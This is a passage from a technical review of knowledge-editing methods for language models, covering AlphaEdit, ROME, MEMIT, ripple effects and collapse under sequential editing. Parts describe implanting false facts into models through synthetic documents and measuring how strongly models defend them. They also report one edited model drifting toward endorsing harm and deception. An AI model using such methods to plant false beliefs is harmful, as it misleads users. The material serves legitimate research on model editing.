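This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per fact. The researchers add the same number of ordinary web pages and train LoRA matrices on the mixture.

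For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and had Claude Sonnet 4 turn each claim into an edit request. They found good requests hard to write. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding the year and the state puts more text around the subject and makes its key less distinct.

The tests went beyond direct questions to tasks where the false fact would affect the answer. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers. Models trained on synthetic documents or given the false fact in a prompt usually used it in these tasks, except when the fact was among the most implausible. AlphaEdit mostly failed,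 often inserting one aspect of a fact without the rest, and adding edits that reworded each claim did not consistently help.

When the researchers challenged the models, prompted models often rejected the false fact, while models trained on synthetic documents usually still affirmed it. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Under either method, models were easily led to reject the most implausible facts. For example, a model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text about it.

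The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. With the total fixed at 40,000, documents generated from more varied instructions did no better than paraphrases of the original description on direct questions, but much better on tasks that used the fact indirectly. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding that paraphrases did not fix context reliance, although Slocum and colleagues did not test where in a text the fact appeared.

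The comparison is weaker evidence about locate-and-edit methods in general, because Slocum and colleagues did not test UnKE, AnyEdit or any other editor designed for passages. They also describe AlphaEdit as changing the first MLP matrix of a single layer, whereas MEMIT, on which it is based, changes the second matrix of several layers. If this description is accurate, their version may have performed worse than the original AlphaEdit.

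### Data, computing time and side effects

Fine-tuning on one passage takes little compute. Training for 25 steps on a passage of about 100 tokens means processing about 2,500 tokens. Synthetic document finetuning processes 20 million, about 8,000 times as many, not counting the web pages. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing the documents at about $80 per fact with Claude Haiku 3.5 and $16 with GPT-4.1 nano. At those prices, the documents for UnKEBench's 1,000 passages would cost between $16,000 and $80,000.

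Smaller sets can be enough, since models usually began to adopt the false facts at between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, the researchers could reuse a smaller set many times with little loss of effect. LoRA matrices of rank one, the same rank as a ROME update, also implanted the facts strongly after ten passes through the data.

Both kinds of training affect the rest of the model. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, the average score on three general tests was 45.1 before editing and 45.2 after fine-tuning, compared with 43.0 after UnKE and 43.6 after AnyEdit. These averages come from only ten edits. On prompts unrelated to the UnKEBench edits, however, fine-tuning changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's answers more than AnyEdit did. ROUGE-L similarity to the original answers was 50.0 after fine-tuning and 60.2 after AnyEdit.

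Training on synthetic documents can make a model bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. After training on false results for the ALS drug Relyvrio, one model mentioned the drug when asked how the US Food and Drug Administration evaluates treatments for rare neurological diseases. Two changes reduced this: mixing web pages into the training data, and starting each synthetic document with a special tag that was left out of the loss. The tag teaches the model to associate the documents with the tag. Even with these changes, the models mentioned their new facts somewhat more often than the original model did.

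For many uses, putting the passage in the prompt is the simplest option. LLaMA2-7B-Chat had a FactScore of 94.6 with the passage in its prompt, while the newer Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 77.9 with tuned fine-tuning. But the passage adds tokens to every request, and someone has to find the right one first. Models may also abandon a prompted claim when challenged, but this matters less for true updates than Slocum and colleagues' results might suggest, because their tests asked models to defend falsehoods against correct objections. Training makes more sense when the model must use the knowledge in many situations where nobody would think to supply the text.

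## Effects of an edit on related and unrelated facts

Because facts in a model are connected, an edit may fail to update facts that follow from the new one, and it may also change unrelated facts. The usual tests reveal little about either problem because they cover only the edited fact and a small set of neighbouring facts.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Suppose an edit makes a model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris". A consistent model would then give these answers:

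| Question | Answer after the edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which country is the Space Needle in? | France | Paris is in France |
| Which river runs through the city where the Space Needle stands? | The Seine | The Seine runs through Paris |
| Which city was the restaurant SkyCity in? | Paris | SkyCity was at the top of the tower |
| How tall is the Space Needle? | 184 metres, as before | Moving a tower doesn't change its height |
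| Which city is Pike Place Market in? | Seattle, as before | The edit is not about the market |

Other answers are debatable. The tower opened for Seattle's 1962 World's Fair, and the edit doesn't determine whether the fair moves too. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, raise the same problem with an edit that gives Michael Jordan's 1998 basketball award to Reggie Miller. It is unclear whether the edit should also mean that Jordan's team missed that year's finals. Benchmarks can therefore test only the consequences their designers consider clear.

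Both kinds of error are likely after a ROME or MEMIT edit, because the key identifies only the subject. The model should give the same height for the tower but a different country, and both answers depend on one new value that was optimized only to produce the word "Paris". The question about SkyCity doesn't name the tower, so it may never produce the edited key.

### What RippleEdits found in 2023

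In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) use the term "ripple effects" for the changes to other facts that an edit implies. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 edits based on facts recently added to Wikidata, 1,000 false edits to random facts and 1,000 false edits to facts about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on average, all about facts within two steps of the edited one.

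They counted only successful edits, and only questions for which the model had shown the necessary knowledge beforehand, so failed edits and missing knowledge can't explain the errors. The table gives average accuracy in GPT-2 XL over the three sets of facts.

| Type of question | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences of the edit | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| New fact combined with a fact about the new object | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
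| New fact reached through a different subject | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Other facts about the edited subject, which should stay | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

In the Space Needle example, these rows correspond to the questions about the country, the river, SkyCity and the tower's height. The last row shows that the edits also caused the model to get many facts about the subject wrong. After a ROME edit, it gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the questions in that row, all of which it had answered correctly before editing.

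The editing methods did much better with other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for the musician Prince, where accuracy was at least 86.8% in every test. They did worst on the consequences of edits to popular subjects. With ROME in GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular subjects. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gap to popular subjects having more facts connected to them.

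Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that LLaMA 7B gave about the consequences of ROME edits. The model avoided answering in 45% of cases, for example by writing "unknown", wrote something false or unrelated in 34.5%, and gave the original answer in only 20.5%. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing, and in LLaMA it scored 29 points higher than ROME on average.

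### Multi-step questions

*MQuAKE* (2023) tests whether an edited model can combine the new fact with others, as in the question about the river. With real-world updates to GPT-J, every editing method except fine-tuning stored the individual facts almost perfectly, but accuracy on multi-step questions fell well below the unedited model's. Letting the model write out its reasoning first recovered much of the loss, so the edited model could often state the new fact but had trouble using it without writing it down. Accuracy fell further as more facts were edited at once, in tests with up to 3,000 groups of edits.

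The position of the edited fact in the chain may also matter. In the river question, the model uses the new fact first and can retrieve it from the tower's name. In the SkyCity question, it has to identify the tower first, and by then the computation may already have passed the edited layer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) tests these cases separately on GPT-J, with 240 questions that use the edited fact in the first step and 359 that use it in the second.

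Zhou and colleagues report more recent MQuAKE results for Llama3-8B. A model passes a question if it assigns a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one.

| Method | Average | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 29.2 | 20.3 | 38.2 | 29.2 |
| MEMIT | 33.8 | 27.1 | 42.0 | 31.4 |
| UnKE | 34.0 | 28.8 | 41.6 | 30.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 40.2 | 36.0 | 48.1 | 34.5 |
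| ROME | 42.0 | 42.4 | 46.5 | 34.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 71.7 | 76.3 | 69.8 | 67.4 |

The unedited model scored 29.2, which is how often the new answer wins without any edit. MEMIT raised this score by less than 5 points and ROME by 13. Most of ROME's gain came from two-step questions, where it improved by 22 points, compared with 5 on four-step questions.

Fine-tuning gained 42 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to training on complete statements instead of only the new object, which they believe helps the model learn how facts are related. This is hard to confirm because the scoring rule also lets a method pass by lowering the probability of the old answer.

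### Why one edit can fail both ways

In June 2026, Huang and colleagues measured both kinds of error for each RippleEdits edit to GPT-J. On average, ROME changed 60.5% of the facts that should change and lost 65.9% of the facts that should stay. MEMIT changed 58.2% and lost 65.9%. AlphaEdit changed more of the facts that should change (66.8%) but also lost more of those that should stay (71.2%).

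Huang and colleagues then looked for patterns in the keys. Facts that should stay the same were lost more often when their keys were close to the edited key, or when many such facts lay close together. For facts that should change, moderate closeness went with better propagation, but very similar keys could make it worse if the facts needed different values. These are correlations across naturally occurring facts, and Huang and colleagues don't treat them as causes.

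Part of the conflict follows from linear algebra, however. Suppose an update $\Delta$ must change the output for the edited key $k$ by $r$ but leave the output for a protected key unchanged. Let $d$ be the cosine similarity between the two keys. The update does nothing along the protected key, so the whole change has to come from the part of $k$ that is perpendicular to it. That part has length $\|k\|\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which gives

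$$\|r\| \le \|\Delta\|\,\|k\|\,\sqrt{1-d^2}$$

where $\|\Delta\|$ is the largest factor by which the update can stretch a vector. At a similarity of 0.9, an update of a given size can produce at most 44% of the change it could make if the keys were perpendicular. At 0.99 the figure is 14%. For two facts about the Space Needle, whose keys are almost identical, protection has to come from the new value itself.

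*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) uses gradients instead of keys to test whether an edit carries over better to facts whose gradients resemble the edited fact's. The tests use ROME and MEMIT in LLaMA2-7B and GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern. With most editors, edits carried over better between facts that pretraining had linked in the model's weights.

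The proposed repair, JNO, searches for the values of the new fact and its consequences together. It penalizes values that differ greatly when their keys are close, and penalizes large changes more heavily when a key resembles a protected one. If the values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO skips the edit. The table shows results for 839 edits to popular subjects in LLaMA3-8B, made in successive batches of ten.

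| Method | Logical consequences | Other names for the subject | Other facts about the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 53.8 | 58.2 | 36.1 |
| MEMIT | 58.3 | 61.1 | 43.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 60.5 | 62.6 | 55.7 |
| JNO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 72.4 |

ROME and MEMIT missed many consequences even though all the methods received a generated list of consequences and wrote those into the model too. JNO skipped 3.7% of the edits, but it still outperformed AlphaEdit when both could skip the same share. JNO depends on the quality of the generated lists, about 90% of which were free of errors in a manual check across three datasets. These scores also include some of the damage from repeated editing, because the edits accumulated in one model.

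### Naming the edited subject first

CounterFact checks specificity with prompts about neighbouring subjects that don't name the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) made the test stricter by putting the edited statement in front of each prompt. After an edit that makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, the prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the correct answer is still French.

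The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct object than to the new one, with each edit tested separately.

| Model and editor | Usual prompt | With the edited statement first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 78 | 52 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| ROME | 76 | 14 |
| MEMIT | 77 | 32 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 83 | 63 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
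| ROME | 79 | 33 |
| MEMIT | 82 | 40 |

The unedited models also did worse with the extra sentence, probably because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The effect of an edit is therefore the difference between the edited and unedited models' scores in the same column. In GPT-J, ROME scored 4 points below the unedited model on the usual test, and MEMIT scored 1 point below. With the edited statement first, the gaps were 30 and 23 points. Constrained fine-tuning was only 9 points below, but it generalizes much less well to rewordings.

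Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues use the term "loud facts" for edited facts that affect unrelated text when the subject is mentioned. For example, a ROME edit to a smaller GPT-2 model changed the Louvre's location to Rome. Once a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", and related words such as "Vatican" became more likely. The method's design explains this well, because the Louvre's name retrieves a vector that strongly favours "Rome", and attention can carry that vector into later, unrelated sentences. Any long text about an edited subject creates the same conditions, so loud facts may contribute to the factual drift that Rosati and colleagues found in long outputs.

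### Locality scores that hardly move

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* argues that the usual scores can miss large changes even when the test prompts are suitable, because they compare the edited model's answer with the dataset's answer instead of with the model's answer before the edit. In the paper's test of 2,000 zsRE specificity questions, the answers of unedited Llama3-8B-Instruct agreed with the dataset's on only about 33%.

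On the questions where they disagreed, the model still scored 37.6% of tokens correct under teacher forcing. Strict matching instead understates accuracy, because the model's output matched the expected wording only 0.5% of the time even when it could answer correctly.

The paper proposes measuring how often the model's most probable next token after each unrelated question is the same before and after editing. After MEMIT wrote 2,000 CounterFact facts in one batch, the usual specificity score fell from 89.3 to 87.7, but the top token stayed the same for only 76.8% of the unrelated questions. On zsRE, the usual score rose from 38.5 to 43.4, while the top token stayed the same for only 43.6%.

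The new measure was also much more sensitive to $\lambda$, MEMIT's weight on old knowledge. Reducing $\lambda$ from 1,500,000 to 150 on CounterFact lowered the share of matching tokens from 95.4% to 74.1%, but lowered the usual score only from 89.7 to 87.1. The new measure also showed a larger difference between AlphaEdit and MEMIT. On CounterFact, their usual scores were nearly identical, at 87.2 for AlphaEdit and 87.7 for MEMIT, but AlphaEdit kept 71.2% of the original top tokens while MEMIT kept 76.8%.

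However, the first token can change even when the fact hasn't. For example, the model might answer "Hugo Weaving" where it used to begin a full sentence with "The". This probably explains some of the drop on zsRE, because the share of answers that exactly matched the expected wording rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, as it would if the edits had taught the model to give shorter answers. The measure therefore shows that behaviour changed, but not how much knowledge was lost.

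### EVK-Bench

A set of written questions can cover only a small part of what a model knows. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces EVK-Bench, which tests points between ordinary prompts in embedding space. The researchers take 2,000 CounterFact prompts and add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, the relation's tokens or all the tokens, which gives 6,000 test inputs. They run each input through the original and edited models and compare the final hidden states. Embedding stability is the average cosine similarity between these states, as a percentage. Text stability is the same measure for 5,000 ordinary prompts related to the edited facts.

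The table shows the results after 1,000 edits. ROME made them one at a time and MEMIT in batches of 100.

| Model and editor | CounterFact specificity (unedited) | Embedding stability | Text stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 52.4 (78.7) | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 67.6 (78.7) | 65.3 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 50.6 (83.9) | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 70.8 (83.9) | 83.7 | 75.7 |
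| Llama-3 8B, ROME | 45.2 (90.0) | 52.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3 8B, MEMIT | 70.1 (90.0) | 83.7 | 71.4 |

Liu and colleagues argue that EVK-Bench detects effects that ordinary benchmarks miss. But in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, embedding stability ranks the five existing editors they tested in the same order as CounterFact specificity. In Llama-3 8B, only AlphaEdit's position differs. ROME's low scores come from models that 1,000 successive edits had badly damaged.

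The stability scores are hard to interpret on their own. The noisy inputs start from the edited prompts, so some of them should still produce the new answer, and even a perfect edit would score below 100. A noisy input also may not match any real sentence, and the similarity score doesn't show how many answers changed. Liu and colleagues also use noisy inputs in an editor, which penalizes changes to the model's predictions on them. Adding this penalty to AlphaEdit raised embedding stability by only 1 to 2 points.

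### Representation shattering

Nishi and colleagues suggest that an edit may damage unrelated facts by distorting the regular shape in which models often arrange related concepts, an effect they call representation shattering. In Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the vectors for the months of the year form a ring. An edit that moves one month to the wrong place may distort the whole ring and damage the facts that depend on its shape.

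To test the idea, they trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in three separate rings. Each fact identifies the entity that is a given number of places (one to four) from another, in a given direction on one of the rings. The trained model recalled between 93.7% and 99.4% of the facts, depending on the ring, and its hidden states reproduced the rings' shape.

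The researchers then used ROME to make one false edit to a ring and varied how far the new answer was from the correct one. They measured distortion by comparing the distances between all pairs of entities before and after the edit:

$$R = \frac{\|D_{\text{after}} - D_{\text{before}}\|}{\|D_{\text{before}}\|}$$

where each $D$ is the table of distances. The results below are for a ring that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

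| Distance from the correct answer | Change in accuracy (points) | Distortion $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 place | −1.9 | 1.80 |
| 2 places | −66.7 | 20.84 |
| 3 places | −75.5 | 25.32 |
| 4 places | −75.4 | 27.28 |

Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy by about 22 points on average. Among those edits, the amount of distortion explained about 90% of the variation in accuracy loss ($r^2 = 0.905$).

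A single edit does far more damage in the artificial model than in GPT-J, where one ROME edit lowered CounterFact specificity by about 4 points, compared with 75 in the artificial model. The artificial model is tiny and stores thousands of facts in two layers, so it has little room to absorb a change. Its facts also depend on one another far more than most real facts do.

There is much less evidence from real models. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to Llama 3 8B Instruct with prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of". The new answers were one, two or three months too early. As the error grew, the ring of months became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general reasoning test, gradually fell. They report similar results for Mamba and preliminary results for countries and cities, which form a tree instead of a ring.

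These results match the hypothesis but don't show that distortion caused the lower scores. MMLU-Redux has little to do with the order of the months, and a larger change to the weights could have independently distorted the ring and harmed reasoning. Nishi and colleagues say that their evidence supports a causal link but is not a formal proof.

### An automated search for side effects

All these tests look for kinds of damage that their designers had already thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to search for differences. The original and edited models answer the same prompts in free text. GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers on one topic and proposes a description of how the models differ. A second language model then uses that description to guess which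 model wrote each new answer. The method keeps the description only if the guesses are better than chance after correcting for the large number of descriptions tested.

They applied this method to one copy of Llama3-8B after ten successive ROME edits based on zsRE. By the usual measures, the edits had mostly worked. Accuracy on the edit prompts rose from 36% to 98%, and accuracy on questions about neighbouring subjects was 80%. Accuracy on questions that required one further step rose only from 57% to 59%.

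The search found three recurring changes:

- The edited model drifted into unrelated text about Belarus, Albania and the USSR. It often described entertainers as political figures, for example.
- It answered ordinary prompts as if they were assessments, with diagnostic labels or rating scales.
- It more often endorsed dominance or justified harm and deception.

A test that compared only the next-token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change on the same kind of personality questions.

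One of the ten edits made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the place where the theatre director Abel Seyler died. Another made Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic, the place where Mohammad Naseem died. Pope and colleagues suggest that the edits' content leaked into other topics, which fits the references to Albania and the USSR. The explanation is less convincing for Belarus, which was not the answer in any of the ten edits.

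On average, 91 of 200 proposed differences passed the test, but most were subtle. On the personality prompts, the second model's scores put a random pair of answers, one from each model, in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The number of confirmed differences fell by roughly half when the researchers used other models to make the guesses. A description that passes the test may still be partly wrong, since one accurate detail may be enough to tell the models apart.

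Pope and colleagues repeated the search three times, but always on the same edited model. They did not test the edits separately or try a different set of ten edits, so it is unclear which edit caused the drift or whether ROME edits usually have such effects.

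## Damage that accumulates over many edits

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights left by the previous one, so errors add up. After enough edits, a model can start repeating a single word, which researchers call model collapse. Part of this damage came from a fault in ROME's released code, and later methods have delayed the rest but not prevented it.

### What the formula leaves out after the first edit

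After $t$ edits, the matrix is $W_t = W_0 + \Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_t$. The next ROME edit uses $W_t$ to calculate how far the output has to move, but it reuses the matrix $C$ estimated once from the original model. The formula therefore minimizes changes to the layer's outputs as the last edit left them, so it does not repair earlier damage. It also gives earlier edits no special protection, because an edited subject's key contributes to $C$ only as often as the sampled Wikipedia text mentions that subject.

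Each edit therefore shifts the outputs for previously edited subjects, as it does for any other key. If $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the keys of the first and second edited subjects, the second edit changes the output for $k_1$ by $(k_2^\top C^{-1}k_1)/(k_2^\top C^{-1}k_2)$ times its change to the output for $k_2$.

In the two-dimensional example, $C = \text{diag}(1, 4)$ and the first key is $(1, 1)$. A second key of $(1, -1)$ is perpendicular to it, but the fraction is $0.75/1.25$, so the second edit shifts the first fact's output by 60% of the change it makes at its own key. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and usually interfere far less, but each edit adds another shift.

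MEMIT accounts for overlap among the keys in one batch but ignores those keys in later batches. Changing the inverse in its formula to $(C_0 + K_pK_p^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$, where $K_p$ contains the keys from earlier batches, would correct this. For one layer with fixed keys and target values, a series of batches would then produce the same weight matrix as one large batch.

Editing several layers causes a further error because a change to layer 3 alters the keys that enter layers 4 to 8, so the stored statistics for those layers gradually stop matching the model. ROME avoids this if it always edits the same layer, because the keys entering a matrix don't depend on that matrix.

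### Gradual forgetting, then sudden collapse

Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, drew four sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts, with no subject repeated within a set. They wrote the facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one at a time and tracked whether new edits succeeded, whether earlier ones survived and how well the model performed on four of the GLUE language tests.

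At first, nearly all of ROME's new edits succeeded, but specificity fell steadily, the model gradually lost earlier edits, and its GLUE scores declined. Then, after between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose almost all the earlier ones and fail the language tasks, and new edits no longer worked.

GPT-J withstood more edits with MEMIT than with ROME, collapsing after about 1,400 single-fact edits. MEMIT also erased just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, although more of its new edits failed. GPT-J kept its performance on the language tasks through most of those edits, but GPT-2 XL lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it collapsed.

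When Gupta and colleagues applied the edits that triggered ROME's collapse to a fresh model, each one ruined it on its own. On average, these "disabling edits" moved the matrix about 400 times as far as normal ones. The researchers' conclusion that disabling edits were a fundamental limitation of ROME later turned out to be wrong. The edit that triggered MEMIT's collapse did no such harm on its own, so the damage must have built up over earlier edits.

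### Single edits that ruin a model

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, searched for such cases with four editing methods, restoring the model after each edit. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the model's average negative log-probability per token, which is low when the model predicts ordinary text well. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as collapse.

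Only ROME on CounterFact passed that threshold, with 77 facts in GPT-2 XL, 85 in GPT-J and 21 in Llama2-7B. These facts make up at most 0.4% of the dataset, so they are easy to miss in average scores. The table shows the worst edit in each model. PIQA offers two answers per question, so guessing scores 50. LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity, before and after | PIQA, before and after | LAMBADA, before and after |
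|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8 → 52.7 | 44.6 → 0.0 |
| GPT-J | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4 → 51.9 | 61.4 → 0.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5 → 50.9 | 68.1 → 0.1 |

The usual locality test can miss this damage. One edit, which changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score but raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity to 6,275.

Yang and colleagues also made 107 successive edits with the facts that had caused collapse, and another 107 with ordinary facts. The first set caused collapse in fewer than 60 edits for nearly every combination of editor and model. On ordinary facts, ROME left Llama2-7B's perplexity almost unchanged at 37.5, while MEMIT raised it to 99.8. The MEMIT edits also reduced the model's accuracy on the Natural Questions dataset from 18.6% to 1.2%, although the researchers say that both methods preserved its abilities. A model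 can therefore lose much of its knowledge at a perplexity far below 1,000.

### Two different keys in ROME's code

*Rebuilding ROME* traced the collapses to a difference between ROME's published formula and its released code. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout. In two places, the code instead uses $k_u$, the key from the prompt with no random prefix:

$$\Delta_{\text{intended}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*} \qquad \Delta_{\text{released}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_u}$$

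The denominator of the intended update is always positive, but in the released version its terms can nearly cancel if the two keys differ. With the example's $k_* = (1, 1)$, the vector $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(1, 0.25)$. If $k_u$ were $(-0.2, 1)$, the denominator would be 0.05 instead of 1.25, and the same gap would produce an update 25 times as large.

Measurements in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) fit this explanation. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 9.60 for ordinary facts and 0.04 for facts whose edits caused collapse, while the numerators differed by only a factor of about two.

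In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the damaging facts have a one-word subject at the start of the prompt, such as "Minecraft". The first token of a text can attend only to itself, and in these models its vectors form a separate cluster from those of later tokens. The bare key comes from that cluster, but the averaged key does not, because a random prefix moves the subject to a later position. Llama and Mistral models normally avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, but they also collapsed when Yang and colleagues removed it. The 21 damaging facts in Llama2-7B have subjects that end in a full stop, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr.", a pattern the researchers do not explain.

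Using the averaged key everywhere stopped the sudden collapses. Using the bare key everywhere also worked in GPT-J, so mixing the two keys had caused the collapses. The table shows CounterFact scores for GPT-J after 5,000 successive edits.

| ROME version | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released code | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Averaged key throughout | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
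| Bare key throughout | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

The correction does not stop gradual damage. With the averaged key, specificity was 80.6 when each edit was made to a fresh copy of the model, but 21 points lower after the 5,000 successive edits. *Rebuilding ROME* also reports that updates still grow and general performance declines over a long series of edits.

The problem facts are still hard to edit with the correction. In Yang and colleagues' test, corrected edits to those facts succeeded only 5.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 30.6% in GPT-J. The edit stores the new value for a subject with text before it, but the test prompt starts with the subject. Adding one of the random prefixes to the test prompt raised both rates to 100%.

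### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT makes changes to common keys costly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule them out. An update $\Delta$ leaves the outputs for all the keys in $K_0$ unchanged if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, which means that it acts only in the null space of $K_0$, the directions that none of those keys use. AlphaEdit finds these directions in three steps:

1. Collect keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and compute $K_0K_0^\top$.
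2. Split this matrix into perpendicular directions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the sampled keys use it.
3. Take the directions with eigenvalues below 0.01 as the columns of $\hat{U}$, and compute $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$.

Multiplying an update by $P$ removes its effect in every other direction. AlphaEdit then minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

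The first term stores the new facts, the second keeps the update small, and the third protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Suppose that the sample contains only the key $(0, 1)$, so that $P = \text{diag}(1, 0)$. For a first edit with the key $(1, 1)$ and residual $(1, -1)$, the formula gives

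$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The output for $(0, 1)$ stays exactly the same, and the new fact gets half of its required change.

With real data the protection is only approximate. GPT-J's keys have 16,384 entries, so 100,000 sampled keys normally use every direction to some extent, leaving no exact null space. AlphaEdit therefore treats rarely used directions as unused. It also can't protect knowledge whose keys are unlike those in the sample.

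Even so, the gains were large in Llama3-8B. The table shows results after 2,000 sequential edits.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

AlphaEdit had less room to improve on MEMIT in GPT-J, where MEMIT's efficacy on CounterFact was still 98.6%. In Llama3-8B, AlphaEdit lost about 22 points of specificity, so its projection failed to protect many facts about neighbouring subjects.

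Later tests showed more serious limits. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, extended testing to 10,000 CounterFact edits in Llama3-8B. With AlphaEdit, the edited model's performance on GLUE collapsed completely after 8,000 edits. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found that sequential AlphaEdit edits scored close to zero in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, even with the original code. The method also needs careful tuning. In Llama 3, raising the weight on the size penalty from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on zsRE edits from 37.2% to 66.7%.

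### Damage to the strongest components of the weights

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause of collapse in the structure of the edited matrices. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_iv_i^\top$$

Each component takes the part of a key along $v_i$ and writes it along $u_i$ with strength $\sigma_i$. When the researchers rebuilt Llama3-8B's MLP matrices from only the strongest components, those making up 5% of the total strength, the model recovered 62.6% of its GLUE performance. Random changes of equal size harmed the model most when they affected the strongest components and hardly at all when they affected the weakest.

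The researchers then made 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 batches. Editing success and GLUE scores stayed stable for about ten batches, then fell almost to zero by the twentieth. Over the same period, the strongest components rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to their original directions.

REVIVE is meant to limit this damage by filtering the updates of an existing editor. It writes each update as $\sum_{ij}\alpha_{ij}u_iv_j^\top$ and sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero if $u_i$ or $v_j$ belongs to one of the strongest components of the original matrix. It uses the weights to choose which directions to protect, whereas AlphaEdit uses a sample of text. The table shows results for Llama3-8B after 10,000 edits in batches of 100.

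| Method | CounterFact efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | zsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |

On average, editors with REVIVE kept 86.3% of the model's GLUE performance after 10,000 edits. Protecting the strongest components prevented the collapse, which is better evidence of a cause than the rotation alone. But the filter also makes updates smaller. In GPT-J, the norm of one edited matrix grew from 105.5 to 20,947 over 10,000 MEMIT edits, but only to 163.5 with REVIVE. Removing an equally large part of each update from the weaker components instead would test whether direction matters as well as size.

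### A theory of weak directions

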